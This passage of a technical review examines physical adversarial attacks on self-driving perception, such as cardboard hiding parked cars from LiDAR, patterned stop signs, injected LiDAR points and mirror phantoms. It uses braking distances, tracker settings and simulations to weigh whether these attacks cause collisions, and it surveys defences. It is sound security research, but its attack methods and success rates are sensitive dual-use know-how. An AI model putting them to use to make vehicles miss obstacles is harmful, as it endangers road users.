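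Paint can change the intensity of the echo, though, and many segmentation networks take intensity as an input. The colour attacks by Xu and colleagues are a reason to test intensity, but the ones that hid cars recoloured the cars themselves. Paint on the road could hide a car only by changing its surroundings, as the cardboard did, and would be a weaker tool than cardboard. The pattern would also have to work in infrared light, where two shades of grey that look different to a camera may reflect equally well. A patch printed to fool a camera could therefore be nearly invisible to a LiDAR, which is one reason sensor fusion might catch it.

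The two kinds of system also differ in human supervision. Sato and colleagues note that LiDAR is common in highly automated vehicles such as robotaxis and rare in cars that need a supervising driver. Tesla's reply relies on that driver, but a robotaxi whose LiDAR segmentation misses a parked car may have nobody at the wheel to take over.

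## Whether a hidden vehicle leads to a collision

Without a human driver, the software must detect the hidden vehicle early enough to brake. After the vehicle is mislabeled and before the car brakes, the software combines results from several sensors, tracks obstacles from scan to scan and plans a path around them. Any of these steps may correct the error.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences and traced how each kind of error spreads through a vehicle. One of their categories covers physical objects that hide something from LiDAR, including the cardboard beside the parked car. In their account, such an attack leads to a collision only if the LiDAR result outweighs the other sensors, the error persists from scan to scan, and the hidden obstacle is close to the approaching car. They worked out these paths by hand from the literature,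 so their review does not show how often a real car meets these conditions.

### The braking distance

A car at speed $v$ that starts to brake after a delay $t_d$ and then slows at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) needs about 14.5 metres to stop, assuming a 0.5-second delay before the brakes act and hard braking at 7 m/s². It covers 5.6 metres during the delay and 8.9 metres while braking. If the software first recognizes a parked vehicle from 10 metres away, the car has 4.4 metres left for braking and hits the vehicle at about 18 mph.

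The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The middle columns of this table give stopping distances, and the last column gives the speed at impact if the software recognizes the vehicle at 10 metres.

| Speed | 0.5 s delay, 7 m/s² | 1 s delay, 7 m/s² | 0.5 s delay, 3.4 m/s² | Impact speed (0.5 s, 7 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 6.6 m | 9.9 m | 10.0 m | Stops in time |
| 25 mph | 14.5 m | 20.1 m | 24.0 m | 18 mph |
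| 35 mph | 25.3 m | 33.1 m | 43.8 m | 33 mph |
| 45 mph | 39.0 m | 49.0 m | 69.6 m | 45 mph |

Under the first set of assumptions, the car can stop within 10 metres from speeds up to just under 20 mph. At 45 mph, it reaches the hidden vehicle before the brakes act. If the brakes acted within a tenth of a second, the time between two scans, the car could also stop from 25 mph.

The cardboard hid the parked car in nearly every scan taken from more than 10 metres away, so the attack works when a vehicle approaching at 25 mph has to decide to brake. At 35 mph, the vehicle has to decide more than 20 metres away. The road test began at 20 metres, so it provides no evidence about whether the cardboard would hide the parked car at that point.

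### What the tracker remembers

A tracker keeps a list of obstacles and updates it with each new scan. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts an obstacle's next position from its earlier ones and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. To ignore brief errors, the tracker adds an obstacle only after detecting it in $H$ consecutive frames and deletes it only after missing it in $R$ consecutive frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists $H$ = 4 and $R$ = 6 for Baidu Apollo, $H$ = 3 and $R$ = 5 for the open-source system Autoware.AI, and $H$ = 4 and $R$ = 40 for a tracker from a research paper.

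At ten scans a second, a tracker that allows six missed detections keeps tracking a hidden car for 0.6 seconds, during which a vehicle at 25 mph travels 6.7 metres. A tracker that allows 40 keeps tracking it for four seconds, during which the vehicle travels 45 metres, longer than the whole approach in the road test.

An attack therefore has to succeed in many scans in a row to remove a car that the tracker already follows. If it hides the car in each scan with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that the car stays hidden for all $R$ scans in a run is $p^R$. For six scans, this is 53% at $p$ = 0.9 and 12% at $p$ = 0.7. For 40 scans, it falls to 1.5% and practically zero. But successive scans show almost the same view, so real errors will tend to come in longer runs than this calculation suggests.

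Tracking does not help if the attack hides the car from the start, because the tracker has no earlier detections to use. The rule for new obstacles also delays recovery, because a single scan that reveals the car is not enough. Waiting from the first revealing scan to the fourth takes 0.3 seconds, which is 3.4 metres of travel at 25 mph.

Zhu and colleagues began their measured drives 20 metres from the parked car, so the drives do not show whether a tracker would already have been tracking it. If it had been, and the cardboard took effect at 20 metres, a tracker with Apollo's setting would delete the parked car when the approaching car was about 13 metres away, assuming it had not slowed down. By then it could no longer stop. If the planner had already started braking, the car would have more room.

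Software can also detect an attack by comparing scans over time. A tracked vehicle that disappears in open view is suspicious, because real vehicles drive away or pass behind something. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, many attacks are too imprecise or intermittent to pass such checks. But if the network labels a car as ground in every scan, a check on detected objects will find no contradiction, because the car was never detected.

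Attackers can also exploit the tracker's use of past frames. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe attacks that shift an object's apparent position for a few frames, after which the tracker keeps predicting a false path for the object. Most of this work assumes the car uses only cameras, so the attacks' effect on a system with LiDAR is uncertain.

### Stop signs that stayed on the list

Wang and colleagues tested how much these later stages matter for camera attacks. They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three earlier attacks designed to make object detectors miss the sign, and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors found the sign in each section of the approach.

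In a driving simulator, researchers deleted the sign from the detection results at the measured rates. A Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers then drove the car at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

| Attack and detector | Frames in which the attack hid the sign | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
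| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The attacks succeeded mostly at long range, where the sign looks small and some detectors miss it anyway. An average over the whole approach does not show how success varied with distance. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres away, YOLO v3 still found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was already tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

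Wang and colleagues then designed a better attack, SysAdv, which takes the car's movement into account. A camera with focal length $f$ sees a sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ with an apparent width of $s = fL/D$. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given apparent width is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s^2},$$

so a sign appears at twice the width in only a quarter as many frames. Earlier attacks had given every width equal weight. SysAdv uses the correct weights and also ignores distances at which the car can no longer stop or cannot yet detect the sign.

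Redesigning the attacks for a moving car raised the average share of runs in which the car passed the stop line from zero to around 70%. For RP₂, the attack's success rate within the critical distances rose from 33.1% to 84.6%, and the car did not stop in any of the ten runs at 25 mph. The original attacks therefore failed partly because they were not designed for a moving car, so their failure is weak evidence that the driving system is safe.

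The finding that the original attacks caused no violations applies to stop signs under one set of assumptions. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, the FTE sign on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With braking of 6 m/s², it caused none with either tracker's settings. An older attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without redesign, and SysAdv raised this to 82%.

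The simulation may also overestimate the tracker's performance because it deleted detections independently in each frame. A real pattern that fools the detector from one angle will probably also fool it in the next few frames. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on a real driving system remains unclear.

Zhu and colleagues likewise measured the network's output without letting the car react. Unlike the stop-sign attacks, their cardboard worked well at the distances that matter at 25 mph, so averaging over distance does not explain their result. It is still unknown whether a tracker would have detected the parked car earlier, or whether data from another sensor would have overridden the LiDAR data.

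### Half a metre can delay the brakes

An attack can make a car brake too late without hiding the vehicle in front of it. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies cars that share sensor data, where one car sends position data falsified by up to 0.5 metres. The simulated receiving car runs a full set of detection, tracking, prediction and speed-control software. The attack makes a stopped vehicle that slightly blocks the receiving car's lane appear to be outside that lane.

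In 4 of 10 runs, the car braked when it was less than 1.5 seconds from impact instead of 2.6 seconds. In the worst run, it was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds, or about 0.6 metres, to go. Stopping from that speed takes 2.7 metres even when braking at 7 m/s². In the other six runs, the attack did not delay braking, although the same false data reached the software.

This attack needs access to the data exchange between cars, which a person at the roadside does not have. But the result is relevant to partial hiding. If a segmentation network labels the side of a parked car as ground, the system may still detect an obstacle but draw its bounding box too small, and the planner may then treat the lane as free.

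### When the camera still detects the car

When cardboard hides a parked car from a LiDAR network, the car is still plainly visible to a camera. Combining the two sensors can therefore prevent a collision, depending on how the system does it. If the system brakes for an obstacle that either sensor detects, the attacker has to hide the car from both. If it needs LiDAR points to locate an obstacle on the road, a camera detection alone may have no effect, as in the Frustum-PointNet test.

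Researchers have rarely tested whether a hidden vehicle leads to a collision. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization had been tested against a system with sensor fusion.

Cao and colleagues tested a laser attack that removes LiDAR points against both LiDAR detectors and sensor fusion. The attack lowered the detection rate of three LiDAR detectors by 43% to 76%. When it removed all of an obstacle's points, the fusion method they tested in Autoware also failed.

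An attacker can also target the camera and LiDAR at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a traffic cone shaped to hide from both sensors in Apollo 5.0. In a simulation at 30 km/h, Apollo hit this cone in all 100 runs and stopped in front of an ordinary cone every time. Unlike most of the component tests, this simulation shows a detection error passing through fusion and planning and causing a collision. It covers only one small object on a single-lane road, and hiding a whole vehicle from both sensors is likely harder.

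### Adding points to a fused detector

The attacker may not have to change the camera image. In *CMS-Attack*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the LiDAR points. Their main target was BEVFusion, a detector that converts camera and LiDAR data into a shared view from above. They took 81 cars that the detector found with high confidence, removed or added points around each car, and measured its confidence again.

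| Change to the LiDAR points | Mean confidence | Cars with confidence below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – |
| Half of the car's points removed | 0.76 | Not given |
| 140 points added as a flat wall | 0.475 | Not given |
| 80 scattered points added | 0.155 | 88.9% |
| 140 scattered points added | 0.053 | 100% |
| Up to 140 points selected by a search | 0.032 | 100% |

Removing half the points lowered the detector's confidence by 5.4%, while adding 80 points lowered it by 81%. The detector was evidently less affected by missing data than by false data that contradicted the camera. The cardboard also works by adding points to the scan, but it was used against a segmentation network without a camera.

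The comparison between adding and removing points is uneven because the removal was random and covered at most 70% of the points. Removing that share lowered the confidence by 7.8% on another set of scans. Removing every point could have a very different effect, as the failure of fusion in Autoware suggests. The effect of added points also depends on the scans, since 80 scattered points lowered the confidence by 56.8% on that other set instead of 81%. Adding points still lowered the confidence far more than removing them in both cases.

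Larger vehicles were harder to hide. With the same limit of 140 points, the attack lowered the detector's confidence by 88.9% for trucks but only 24.7% for buses. Wang, Cao and colleagues say the drop was smaller for buses because buses have many more real points on them.

Most of these attacks had access to the detector's internal signals. Another version, which observes only the final boxes and makes at most ten attempts, pushed the confidence below 0.3 for 59% of 78 cars. In the final boxes, however, the car disappeared in only 7 cases. In 63, the main failure was an extra object nearby, and every attempt failed on the other 8. A planner might well brake for the extra object, so many of these successes need not lead to a collision.

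In the one example that Wang, Cao and colleagues examined closely, the attack changed the strength of the camera, LiDAR and fused signals inside the network by less than 1%, yet reduced the confidence by 96%. Software that checks for unusually strong or weak signals would probably miss the attack.

A simple filter that discards points unusually far from their neighbours worked better, raising the mean confidence for 50 attacked cars from 0.115 to 0.642. It removed about 6,000 points per scan, which was 18% of the total and 43 times as many as the attack had added. Wang, Cao and colleagues expect such a filter to harm ordinary detection, but they did not measure its effect on unattacked scans or test it against an attacker who places the points closer together to get past it.

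*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated adding and removing points in real driving sequences. Models with better scores on standard benchmarks tended to resist removal better but were more vulnerable to added points. A more accurate detector could therefore be safer against a laser that removes a car's points but less safe against false points.

All the experiments in *CMS-Attack* alter stored data one scan at a time, without a tracker or planner. They show that camera-LiDAR fusion can fail even when the camera image is unaltered, but they don't show that a car would fail to brake.

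### Obstacles without a class

The planner can avoid a collision as long as it registers something solid in its path, even if the obstacle is not identified as a car. An occupancy grid provides this information by dividing the area around the vehicle into cells and marking those that contain an obstacle, whatever its class. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) note in *MirrorGuard* that points in such a grid can stop a vehicle even when the detector labels them only as "unknown".

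This is a promising defence against the cardboard attack, which leaves the parked car's points in the scan. But it works only if the software identifies the ground without using the segmentation network. If the software fills the grid only after deleting every point that the network labels as ground, the parked car will be missing from the grid too.

A geometric check can fit a plane to the road and treat anything more than a set height above it as an obstacle. On a flat road with a limit of 0.3 metres, the upper 1.2 metres of a 1.5-metre-tall car would still count as an obstacle, regardless of how the points were labelled. Hills and kerbs make the limit harder to choose. The autonomous vehicle brakes for harmless bumps if the limit is too low and may miss small objects if it is too high.

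Another class-independent method detects objects by their shadows. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) describes searching for empty regions close in front of the autonomous vehicle, then examining the points between the sensor and each region to find what blocks the beams. A car labelled as ground still blocks them, so its shadow can reveal it. However, an attacker can imitate part of this evidence, as Shadow Hack does by using dark surfaces to create false gaps.

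Neither method helps much when a laser has removed the vehicle's points, because there is then nothing to mark on the grid and the shadow search finds no object in front of the gap.

A car that brakes for anything solid is also vulnerable to attacks that create false obstacles. A roadside mirror can redirect the LiDAR's beams to a real object elsewhere, so that the sensor records a copy of that object where nothing stands. In a simulation in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a car reacted to such a phantom, and the following car hit it from behind. Bouferroum and colleagues found the same sequence with Autoware driving a simulated vehicle. Their phantom comes from real laser pulses, so the timing and fingerprinting features of newer sensors do not detect it.

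The MirrorGuard defence searches for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors, then for points that seem to lie behind them. Because a mirror is opaque, such points must be reflections. They should also be dim, because the light strikes the mirror on the way out and again on the way back. A mirror that reflects a share $\rho$ of the light multiplies the returning power by $\rho^2$, so at 80% reflectance 64% remains.

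On nine real recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the points that were not reflections. In the simulation, it prevented both the false stop and the crash. It waits a few scans before confirming a phantom and holds back only points in the direction of a suspected mirror. If one of those points belongs to a real obstacle, a car moving at 25 mph travels another 1.1 metres during each scan of waiting.

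Bouferroum and colleagues did not study object hiding, so their results do not show whether an attacker could make the filter delete a real car. The same risk arose with CARLO, which rejected false vehicles but could not restore missing ones. A system that combines a class-independent grid with a phantom filter needs tests against hiding and phantom attacks at the same time.

### Public evidence about deployed systems

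Researchers mostly attack Apollo and Autoware, which are open source. Apollo 3.0's LiDAR software includes a segmentation step, and in Autoware a detector's label is not the only thing that can make a car stop. None of these studies establishes whether a commercial robotaxi labels every LiDAR point, or whether its planner would prioritize a "ground" label over other evidence. Wang and colleagues leave tests on commercial systems such as Tesla's to future work.

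Even less is known about end-to-end systems. Zhang, Luo and colleagues exclude them from their review, and Wang, Cao and colleagues list them as future work. A network that turns sensor data directly into a path may have no vehicle label for an attacker to change, and it may also have no separate tracker or obstacle grid to catch the mistake. An attacker would have to change the path itself, and the success rates for relabelled points are weak evidence of how hard that is.

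The usual score for such systems can also be misleading. *AD²* (2026) evaluates three attacks on the visual perception of end-to-end systems in a simulator, where the car's reactions affect what it sees next. It uses the driving score

$$DS = R \prod_i p_i,$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes and each infraction multiplies the score by a penalty $p_i$. Hitting another vehicle carries a penalty of 0.6. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle on the way scores 60, and a car that stops halfway without hitting anything scores 50. For a hiding attack, the collision rate is the more useful number.

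There appears to be no recorded case of someone hiding a vehicle from LiDAR segmentation to attack a car in public service. In the known demonstrations, researchers controlled the site, the vehicle or the simulator. The lack of reported cases is only modestly reassuring, because a successful attack could later look like an ordinary perception failure. To tell the difference, investigators would need the raw scans and a reason to examine the objects near the parked car that the system missed.
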